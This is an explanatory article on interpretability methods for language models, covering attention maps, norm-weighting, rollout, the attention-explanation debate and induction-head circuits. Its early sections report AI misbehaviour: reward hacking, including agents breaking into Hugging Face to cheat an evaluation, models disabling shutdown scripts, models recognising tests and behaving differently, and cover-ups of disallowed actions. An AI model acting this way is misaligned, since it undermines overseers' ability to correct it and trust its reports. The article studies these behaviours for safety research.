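# Interpretability methods for attention patterns, internal representations and written reasoning in large neural models

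## What interpretability tries to find out, and what there is to inspect

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that make these models can look up every number inside them but usually cannot explain why a model gave one answer rather than another.

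Large neural models are hard to interpret because nobody writes the steps they follow. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, the weights, until the network predicts text well. A guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes such models as "grown, not built". Someone debugging ordinary software can read source code in which a programmer has named the variables and divided the work into functions, but the parts of a network have no names. While it processes a sentence, the network produces long lists of numbers, its activations, which mean nothing to a human reader, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

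Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, although researchers first hoped that each neuron (one entry in those lists) would stand for one concept, such as cats or chairs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of them. In Astral Codex Ten's illustration, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so the scheme gains nothing at that size, but 10,000 neurons form almost 50 million pairs. The combinations can interfere with each other. If a sentence mentions a cat on a chair, all three neurons fire, so the pair for "bread" is active too.

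Asking a model for its reasons is not enough to establish how it reached an answer. It produces the explanation through the same kind of computation as the answer, and the explanation can satisfy the person who asked without correctly describing how the answer was computed.

### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. Suppose a user types "Paris is in" and the model has to predict what comes next. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here there are three, and the model makes its prediction from the position of the last one, "in".

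A lookup table supplies each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers known as its embedding. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The model also needs information about word order, which some designs add to the embedding and others bring in during the attention step. A large model then passes the vector through dozens of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer does this to the vector x at one position:

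x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, the usual name for the feed-forward block. The plus signs matter for interpretability because each block adds its output to what was already there. The final vector is therefore a sum of contributions, and a researcher can study each one separately.

The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of many attention heads working in parallel, each with its own weights. The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the standard formula for one head:

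softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token position. The head computes them by multiplying the residual stream vectors by three learned matrices. A row of Q is that position's query, a row of K its key and a row of V its value. Kᵀ is K with rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. To compute a dot product, the head multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives a large score when the vectors point in similar directions. d is the number of entries in each query and key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score in a row and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. The head multiplies them by V to get a weighted average of the value vectors, then uses another matrix to convert that average into a vector it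 can add to the residual stream.

As a made-up example, let d be 64, and let the query at "in" have dot products of 16 with the key at "Paris", 0 with "is" and 8 with "in". Dividing by √64 = 8 gives 2, 0 and 1, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. About two thirds of what the head brings to this position therefore comes from "Paris". Without the division, "Paris" would get more than 99.9 per cent. Dot products tend to grow as vectors get longer, and once softmax puts nearly all the weight on one position, small changes to the model's weights hardly alter the result, so training has almost no signal to work from. In a language model, each position can read only from itself and earlier positions; the software sets the weights for later ones to zero.

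The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers (the neurons), applies a simple non-linear function to each, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at "in" into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The software then selects a token, perhaps "France", appends it to the text and repeats the process.

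A researcher can therefore inspect a model's weights, its activations and the text it writes. The weights stay fixed once training ends and apply to every input. The activations, which include attention patterns and residual stream vectors, are specific to one input.

### Reasoning models

The text a model writes has become more important since companies began to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. Writing these steps helps because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and so can do only a limited amount of computation per token. Each token the model writes becomes input for all later ones, so a long chain of thought lets the model do far more computation than a single pass allows.

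Companies develop this habit through reinforcement learning. The training software gives the model a task with a checkable result, such as a mathematics problem or a program that has to pass certain tests. The model makes a number of attempts, a checker scores them, and the software adjusts the weights so that the tokens in high-scoring attempts become more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. Checking a step or abandoning a failed approach raises the score, so the model learns to do both more often. In the simplest version, the score depends only on the final result, so training favors whatever chain of thought leads to good results, whether or not it is a complete or accurate record of the computation.

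The same process can reward cheating. If an attempt gets past the checker without solving the task, training strengthens whatever produced the attempt, a problem known as reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) cites an extreme case from July 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, claims to have found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and that small classifiers can detect in real time.

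### What researchers want to know

Some of the work is basic science. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in a range of contexts, much as a biologist might study an organism that nobody designed. The field includes companies, non-profit groups and universities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), for example, has authors from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT, among other institutions.

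Other projects start from a fault. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a set of mathematics problems on a computer, with a warning that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem, before it had finished the set. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the chain of thought and hypothesised that the model was sometimes giving the mathematics priority over a conflicting instruction, rather than trying to protect itself. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied. In follow-up work by the research group Palisade, some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so the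 explanation holds for Gemini but perhaps not for other models.

Reading a model's text is less useful when the behaviour of interest does not appear in it. Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 per cent. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8 per cent. The subtracted direction might also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused part of the rise. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened but think it should be checked. In a later audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used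 a tool that translates activations into sentences and found cases in which the model registered that it was being tested without mentioning it in its text.

Developers would also like to predict what a model will do on untried inputs. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concedes that no company can put a model in every possible environment, so testers rely on a sample and hope that the results carry over. Behaviour in real use may differ from the test results in an unexpected direction. OpenAI found that models with high rates of what it calls metagaming, which concerns what a model takes a test to be measuring, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. If researchers knew the mechanism behind a behaviour, they could in principle work out when it would appear. Such predictions are the most valuable thing interpretability might offer, but also the furthest from being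 routine.

### How much of a network to explain

For several years the field's best-known programme was the ambitious form of mechanistic interpretability, which aimed to take a whole network apart and describe how all its parts work together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, compare this goal to reading a computer program. The goal is attractive because the weights are the same for every input, so a correct account of them would also cover situations no tester has thought of.

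Turner and colleagues describe two obstacles. Neurons mix several concepts, and methods that separate the mixture into cleaner parts, or features, address only this first obstacle. The second is that features influence one another through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so their connections overlap too. Two features that never occur together in real text can therefore appear strongly linked, and someone reading the weights would mistake the link for a working part of the model. Anthropic's researchers had already found that many links in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. To identify such spurious links individually and measure their effect, Turner and colleagues trained a transformer with a single layer, still far from commercial models, which have dozens.

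Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from the ambitious goal over the preceding year, partly because progress, including its own, had been disappointing. Nanda and colleagues also write that most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now matters, which involves large models, long chains of thought and agents working in complicated environments. In addition, more capable models had made it possible to study safety problems that researchers could previously only speculate about. The team now recommends choosing a concrete task that stands in for a real safety goal, trying the simplest methods first, and judging the work by whether it accomplishes the task. Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, reported Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

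Their main example is their own work on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The team spent much of 2024 on these and measured progress by how accurately the sum reproduced the original activation. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given score meant for understanding the model. The team learned more from testing a prediction that could fail, that a classifier built on these features would hold up better on unfamiliar data. It mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders were, however, good for finding things researchers had not thought to look for. The team concluded that the method was useful but did not justify as much effort as the field was putting into it.

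Some researchers think this way of judging research will do damage. One commenter on the post argued that nobody could have planned the most important discoveries around their applications, and imagined Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical effects of their theories. Nanda and colleagues reply that this "might be true", and that their team disagrees about it. They want some people to continue with open-ended work, but they believe curiosity already draws more researchers to it than its results warrant. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that methods that use a model's internals need more resources than methods that ignore them. If both are judged on the same scores, the post argues, the projects that survive will be those that score well, whether or not they improve anyone's understanding.

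The ambitious programme continues. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on it. But priorities have changed at Anthropic, where much of the programme began. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He points to incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computers or tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators then needed to know what had driven the model's decisions. He also expects written reasoning to become a less dependable guide as newer models do more of their work without writing it down. The team still plans to do basic science, though part of it will be broader descriptions of how a model behaves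 internally.

Others think the original goal was a mistake. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that a large network is a complex system, like the weather, and that cataloguing its parts is not a useful way to work out its behaviour. They would rather start with high-level patterns and work down. In a reply to the DeepMind post, a commenter who appears to be Hendrycks called the team's change of course "entirely foreseeable" and criticised the field for deferring to a few admired figures.

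Much of this dispute depends on what the unexplained part of a network contains. Nanda and colleagues suspect that models have some clear structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Successful work so far has dealt with the clear structure. Understanding that structure may well be enough to detect whether a model has recognised a test, but not to certify that it has no hidden objective, because a behaviour that appears once in a million conversations could depend on the messy rules. The case for the ambitious programme is strongest where such a guarantee is needed, but its supporters have yet to provide one for any frontier model.

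### Faithful, plausible, monitorable

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all. For example, a model might choose answer B because of a hint in the prompt, then write a tidy derivation ending in B. The derivation is plausible and may even be correct, but it is not faithful, since the model would have chosen C if the hint had said C. People tend to judge explanations by plausibility because they can't assess faithfulness just by reading.

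Monitorability, a more practical notion, is how well an observer who reads a model's reasoning and actions can predict a given property, such as whether the model is cheating. It does not require full faithfulness, since a chain of thought might misdescribe how the model did the arithmetic but still mention that it had opened the file with the answers, which is enough for a monitor looking for cheating. A faithful record would be of little use to a monitor if it were in a shorthand that nobody can read. Monitorability has to be judged separately for each property, because the same text may reveal cheating but give no hint that the model has recognised a test.

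Researchers also distinguish methods by the access they need. Black-box access covers only the model's inputs and outputs, which may include its chain of thought. White-box access adds the weights and activations. Nanda and colleagues say they once expected white-box methods to be more rigorous because they look inside the model, but no longer do. The access a method needs is also separate from its purpose. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction from Sonnet 4.5's activations, they used the internals mainly to control the model, while the investigators of the shutdown case reached an explanation without examining the model's internals.

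### Kinds of evidence

The researchers in the shutdown case used two kinds of evidence. They read the chain of thought, which suggested a cause, and then tested that cause by revising the prompt. Reading alone would have given them a plausible explanation but no way to know whether it was faithful. Interpretability research draws on six kinds of evidence, and a method that answers one of the questions below may be little help with the others.

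| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Read attention patterns, activations or written reasoning | What information is present, and where? |
| Decomposition | Rewrite activations or weights as a combination of simpler parts | Which concepts might the model be using? |
| Intervention | Remove or change a part, or a piece of the text, and run the model again | Does the output depend on it? |
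| Tests with a known answer | Plant a mechanism or a goal in a model and see whether a method finds it | How often is the method right, and how often does it raise a false alarm? |
| Theory | Prove what a type of network can compute, or what a type of explanation can establish | Which explanations are impossible, or impossible to tell apart? |
| Findings on deployed models | Apply the methods to commercial models in training, audits and use | Do the methods work at full scale, on behaviour that nobody planted? |

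## Reading attention maps

An attention map is a picture of one head's attention pattern on one input. It is usually a square grid with a row for each position that reads and a column for each position it can read from, with darker cells for larger weights. A row shows how the head divided its attention at that position. In the "Paris is in" example, the darkest cell in the row for "in" is under "Paris". A column shows which positions read from a given token. In models that predict the next token, the cells above the diagonal are empty. Instead of a grid, some tools print the sentence twice, side by side, and draw lines between the words, with darker lines for larger weights.

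### What early studies saw

Attention maps became popular because they are very easy to produce and often look meaningful. Much of the early work examined BERT, a Google model from 2018 that reads a whole passage at once and learns by filling in hidden words. Its base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, so every passage yields 144 maps. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) collected these maps for 1,000 Wikipedia passages in *What Does BERT Look At?* Some heads followed position, with four putting more than half of their attention on the previous token and five on the next. Others, mostly in the lower layers, spread their attention so thinly that no single word got more than about a tenth of it.

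The team then checked whether any of BERT's heads tracked grammatical relations, which BERT had not been explicitly taught. For each word, they treated the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction of a grammatical relation, and compared the predictions with human annotations of Wall Street Journal articles. One head in layer 8 linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 40.0 per cent for the best fixed-distance rule, which picks the word two places to the left. Another head in the same layer linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.7 per cent for the best fixed-distance rule.

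Some of the high scores were unimpressive because a fixed rule also scored well. The best head for verb particles (the "up" in "give up") reached 99.1 per cent, but a fixed rule reached 91.4. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head beat the rule by only 0.2 points. No head did well on grammar as a whole, and the best got 34.5 per cent of all relations right. When Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on the attention weights of all the heads, with some information about the words, it got 77 per cent right, so the grammatical information is spread over many heads. These scores establish that the attention maps correlate with grammar, but not that BERT relies on those heads when it fills in a word.

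Researchers also learned to recognise heads by the shapes in their maps. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) lists several from earlier work. A diagonal line, where each position attends to a token a fixed distance away, can come from a previous-token head or from an induction head, which continues a repeated sequence by looking up what followed last time. A vertical stripe means that many positions attend to the same token, which earlier studies linked to rare words and single letters. Dense blocks, where a run of positions attends to another run, appeared where a few activations were unusually large.

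### Attention sinks

The darkest stripe in an attention map often falls on a token that carries little information. BERT's input has a separator token after each of its two paragraphs, and Clark and colleagues found that these separators received more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. Evenly spread attention over the 128 tokens would have given the two separators about 1.6 per cent together.

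The team's preferred explanation was that heads attend to the separators when nothing else is relevant. The weights in a row have to sum to one, so a head must put its weight somewhere, and putting it on the separators may do little harm. The direct-object head fitted this explanation, since most words other than nouns attended to a separator. From layer 5 upwards, gradients (estimates of how much the output would change if a number inside the model changed slightly) also suggested that more or less attention to the separators would hardly affect BERT's output. Another possible explanation was that the separators collect a summary of the paragraph for other heads to use. In that case, attention from the separators should spread widely across the paragraph, but more than 90 per cent of it went to the separators themselves.

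Researchers now call such tokens attention sinks. In models that read from left to right, the sink is usually the first token, which every later position can attend to. Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. Some large ones similarly put heavy attention on patches of plain background, which makes the maps look speckled. Adding a few blank tokens, known as registers, to the input gives the heads somewhere else to put this attention and largely cleans up the maps. In both text and images, a heavy weight on a sink is poor evidence that its content mattered.

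### Norm-weighted attention

An attention weight also says nothing about the size of the vector it multiplies. Suppose the value vectors in the "Paris is in" example have lengths of 0.1, 5 and 1:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| is | 0.09 | 5 | 0.45 |
| in | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |

"Paris" gets most of the attention, but "is", which gets the least, contributes more than the other two tokens combined. The earlier claim that "Paris" supplies about two thirds of the head's output at this position holds only if the value vectors are equally long. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives a more extreme example, in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2, twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

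Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this observation into a method. They write a head's output at position i as a sum over the positions j that it reads from:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(x) = (xWⱽ + bⱽ)Wᴼ

αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and xⱼ is the vector at position j. Wⱽ and bⱽ turn xⱼ into a value vector, which Wᴼ then maps into the residual stream to give f(xⱼ). They plot the length of αᵢⱼf(xⱼ) instead of αᵢⱼ alone. They measure the length after Wᴼ because that matrix can also stretch or shrink the vector.

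In BERT, the separators had large attention weights but short vectors, and the larger the weight, the shorter the vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). The separators therefore contributed little, which supports the idea that heads use them to do nothing. BERT also reduced the contribution of common words by shortening their vectors. A word's frequency rank correlated with the length of its vector (0.75, with rarer words having longer vectors) but hardly at all with its attention weight.

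Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the method on a task with known answers. They trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to work out which German word matched each English one. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent with attention weights and 25.0 per cent with vector lengths. Two standard alignment programs had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 per cent. Length is still an incomplete measure of importance, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, and later layers may not use a head's output.

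### Attention rollout

A different problem appears in deeper layers. After several rounds of attention, the vector at the position of "Paris" contains information from other tokens too, so a head in layer 20 that attends to this position is not simply reading the word "Paris". Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace attention back to the input words. It averages the maps of all heads in a layer into one table, W, and mixes this table with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

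A = 0.5W + 0.5I

The identity matrix stands for the residual stream, which carries each position's vector forward unchanged. Rollout then multiplies the tables of all layers, with the last layer on the left:

R = A_L … A₂A₁

Each entry of R is the sum of the weights of all paths from an input token to a final position, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it. For example, in a two-layer model with a two-token input, the second token might give 0.8 of its attention to the first token and 0.2 to itself in the first layer, then 0.2 and 0.8 in the second. Mixing in the identity turns these rows into 0.4 and 0.6, then 0.1 and 0.9. The first token reaches the second position by two paths. One goes directly through the second layer and has weight 0.1. The other goes through the first layer and is then carried forward, with weight 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Rollout therefore gives the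 first token 0.1 + 0.36 = 0.46, whereas the last layer's map shows only 0.2.

Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a small six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model should rely on "key". They blanked out each word in turn and recorded how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, the attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, and rollout had 0.71. In a version of BERT trained to judge sentiment, they compared the methods with gradients instead, and rollout raised the correlation only from 0.09 to 0.13.

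Rollout ignores the lengths of the value vectors and everything the feed-forward blocks do. It treats all heads in a layer alike and weights attention and the residual stream equally in every layer, whatever their actual sizes. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore warns that its term "information flow" refers to flow within this approximation, not the exact changes in the model's vectors.

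The method also ignores which answer the model gave. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies rollout to images, points out that the result is the same whichever class scores highest. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog, rollout can't separate the evidence for "cat" from the evidence for "dog".

Models that generate text pose a further difficulty, because early tokens are visible to more positions and so collect more weight. Abnar and Zuidema worked with a model that did not restrict which tokens each position could see, and they advised others to correct for this bias in models that do. *AtMan* (2023) tried an adapted version of rollout on generative models and compared it with its own method, which manipulates attention and measures the effect on the output. On a question-answering dataset, rollout had a mean precision of 23.1, against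 73.7 for the new method. On images, much of rollout's weight fell on the last two patches, wherever the object was. Researchers tend to favor their own methods in such comparisons, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

### Is attention an explanation?

While some researchers refined the maps, others questioned whether attention explains predictions at all. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, with a single attention layer near the output. Their argument has three premises:

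1. If attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word mattered.
2. If they do explain it, different weights should lead to a different prediction.
3. In these networks, neither condition holds consistently.

Jain and Wallace ranked the words in each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on posts about baseball and hockey. The other two measures generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. Agreement was far higher, at about 0.65 on both datasets, in a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention step. They suspected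 that the recurrent network had already mixed information from different words before attention acted on them, which is the same problem that rollout is meant to address between layers.

For the second condition, they changed only the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. On one negative film review, the model put its largest weight on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. The researchers found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and produced the same prediction. Even shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. Across the datasets, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and the difference they found was often close to the maximum possible. The exception was hospital records of patients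 with diabetes, where a few telltale words determined the prediction and moving attention away from them changed it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's results on agreement but not their conclusion from the altered weights. They objected that a network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with all its others, while Jain and Wallace had made up new weights for each text separately and had not found a model that would produce them. They also objected that an explanation need not be the only one. A classifier that reduces a 179-word review to one number can reach that number in many ways, but it still used one particular set of weights.

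They backed this up with four tests. In the first, they forced the networks to weight all words equally. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases, by less than one percentage point. They excluded both datasets from the later tests, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". In the second, they retrained the network from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights normally vary. On diabetes records, the weights for patients without the diagnosis varied widely between runs, so the large changes that Jain and Wallace found there were less surprising.

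The third test asked whether the weights contain information that another model could use. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simple classifier that looks at each word in isolation and supplied it with weights from different sources. For the fourth, they trained a complete adversary, a network that had to match the original's predictions on every text while keeping its attention as different as possible. It succeeded to a degree. On film reviews, it matched the original's accuracy with clearly different attention, though the weights could not move as far as when the researchers altered each text separately. They then supplied the adversary's weights to the simple classifier too, with these F1 scores:

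| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier performed better with the original weights than with any it could learn itself. It performed much worse with the adversary's weights on three of the four datasets, which suggests that the original weights were not arbitrary and had picked out useful words.

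Jain and Wallace's finding that attention weights agree poorly with other measures still holds, although they concede that gradients and deletions are not a ground truth either. Their claim about alternative weights holds in a weaker form, since trained adversaries exist for some tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter advise caution to anyone who wants one true, faithful account from attention, but they showed that the weights contain information about which words are useful, and they argued that a map can still serve as a plausible explanation. Much of the disagreement arose because the two teams expected different things of an explanation. Attention weights show which words the attention layer emphasised, but weights that can change without affecting the answer don't settle why the model called the review negative rather than positive.

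Neither paper tested transformers, where the case for reading a single map as an explanation is weaker still, because a map covers one head among hundreds and the residual stream carries information that bypasses that head. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe how researchers went on to remove heads and measure what changed, and now see maps mainly as a source of hypotheses. They credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with arguing that such interventions are necessary. In the 2019 paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter claim less than that. They propose four tests and conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on the kind of explanation wanted.

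### Reading millions of maps

The largest version of StarCoder2, a family of models that write code, produces 1,920 attention maps for a single prediction, which is too many to read by eye. Katzy and colleagues therefore trained a second network to recognise recurring shapes in the maps. Their system, AP-MAE (attention pattern masked autoencoder), treats each map as a greyscale image, hides half of it and learns to fill in the missing half. They trained it on 72 million maps from three sizes of StarCoder2, all produced while the models were completing Java code correctly. Attention sinks caused problems here too, because a few very large weights obscured the rest. The system learned the main shapes only after the team put the weights on a logarithmic scale.

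The team then grouped similar maps head by head. The groups included the familiar diagonals and stripes, along with squares that the team had not seen described before. The squares disappeared when the team fed the models random tokens, so they may be a sign that a head is doing something useful with the text.

Next, the researchers tried to predict from the maps alone whether a completion was right. For each completion, they noted which group every head's map belonged to and gave this list to a classifier. Half the completions were correct, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The classifier scored 55 to 70 per cent, depending on the task. It did best at judging whether the model had ended a line correctly, and reached only 55 to 60 per cent for variable names and text strings. The maps' shapes carry some information about errors, but for most tasks too little for a practical error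 detector.

The classifier also showed which heads it relied on most. Katzy and colleagues switched off growing numbers of these heads, testing each setting on 1,000 completions that the model had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. In the best case, line endings in the largest model, the number of correct completions rose by 271. For text strings, the best gain was 112. The 13.6 per cent gain in the paper's abstract appears to come from the line-ending result, since 271 is 13.6 per cent of 2,000. The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use than on this artificial mixture, because a model that is usually right has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to lose.

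Switching off more heads destroyed the models' ability to do the task. The smallest model, which has 720 heads, got every completion on text strings wrong after the team switched off 100 of the heads most associated with errors, or 200 of those most associated with correct answers. Accuracy fell only gradually when the team chose heads at random.

Switching off a few heads helped whether the classifier had associated them with errors or with success. If the maps revealed which heads do harm, only switching off the heads associated with errors should have helped. The researchers suspect that several mechanisms in the model compete to produce the answer and that removing a few heads resolves the competition, but they have not tested this idea. They recommend AP-MAE as a low-compute way to choose which heads to study with more detailed methods, since it finds patterns without explaining what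 produces them.

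## Explaining why a head attends where it does

An attention map shows how a head divided its attention, but not why "Paris" received more than "is". The weights come from dot products between queries and keys, so an explanation has to identify what in the two vectors made their dot product large.

### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

One part of a head's weights determines where it attends, and another part determines what it copies from there. Let xᵢ be the residual stream vector at the position that reads, and xⱼ the vector at a position it can read from. If W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys, the dot product of the query at i with the key at j, known as the attention score, is

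sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

With αᵢⱼ again standing for the attention weight, the head adds this vector to position i:

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

These formulas leave out the constant terms that some models add. W_QK is the QK circuit and W_OV is the OV circuit. A researcher who holds the attention weights fixed at their recorded values can treat the rest of the head as a linear map, in which doubling xⱼ doubles what the head copies from position j.

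Because the circuits are separate, a head copies the same information from a token whichever position attends to it. Suppose a head helps a model complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" by attending from "in" and "at" back to "keep". The OV circuit receives only the vector for "keep" in both cases, so it raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" each time. The head therefore also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Researchers often find such errors in the weights of very small models.

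### Splitting a score into pairs of features

To interpret xᵢ and xⱼ, researchers rewrite each one as a sum of features, usually features that a sparse autoencoder has learned. Say that feature a has direction uₐ and strength fₐ at the reading position, and feature b has direction v_b and strength g_b at the other. Then

xᵢ = Σₐ fₐ uₐ + εᵢ and xⱼ = Σ_b g_b v_b + εⱼ

where the ε terms are whatever the features fail to capture. Substituting both sums into the formula for the score and multiplying out gives

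sᵢⱼ = Σₐ Σ_b fₐ g_b (uₐᵀ W_QK v_b) + terms containing εᵢ or εⱼ

Each term in the double sum belongs to one query feature and one key feature. Its size depends on how strong the two features are and how strongly the QK circuit connects them. In the "Paris is in" example, the query at "in" and the key at "Paris" had a dot product of 16, which might break down like this:

| Query feature at "in" (strength) | Key feature at "Paris" (strength) | Connection in the QK circuit | Contribution |
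|---|---|---|---|
| a place comes next (4) | capital city (3) | 1 | 12 |
| a place comes next (4) | start of the text (1) | 0 | 0 |
| preposition (2) | capital city (3) | 0.5 | 3 |
| preposition (2) | start of the text (1) | 0.5 | 1 |

Three quarters of this made-up score comes from one pair, so a researcher could reasonably say that the head attended to "Paris" because the model expected a place and "Paris" is a city. If the ε terms made up most of the score, the sum would not explain why the head attended there.

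### How an induction head works

The best-understood attention mechanism is the induction head. If a text contains [A][B] and later [A] again, the head attends from the second [A] to [B] and makes [B] the more likely next token. For example, the text might mention "Aunt Sally" and, some sentences later, "Aunt". In the simplest version, two heads in different layers produce the answer "Sally":

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At "Sally" it copies information about "Aunt", so the residual stream there now records that the previous token was "Aunt".
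2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query at the second "Aunt" from the current token. Its QK circuit gives a high score to any key that records the same token as the previous one, and the key at "Sally" does.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "Sally" to the second "Aunt", which raises the logit for "Sally".

A model with a single attention layer cannot do this, because no earlier head has copied information about the preceding token to the position of "Sally". This dependence on an earlier head is called K-composition, meaning that one head's keys contain another head's output. The head attends to "Sally" because of the token before it. As *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) points out, the identity of the attended token hardly matters to the attention pattern.

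Another mechanism can produce the same attention map for the induction head, so a researcher could not tell the two mechanisms apart from that map alone. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a version in which the early head, at the second "Aunt", attends to the first "Aunt" and copies its position. The later head uses this position, shifted forward by one, in its query and so attends to "Sally". This is Q-composition, since the early head's output enters the query instead of the key. It works only in models that store positions in the residual stream, which many current models do not do.

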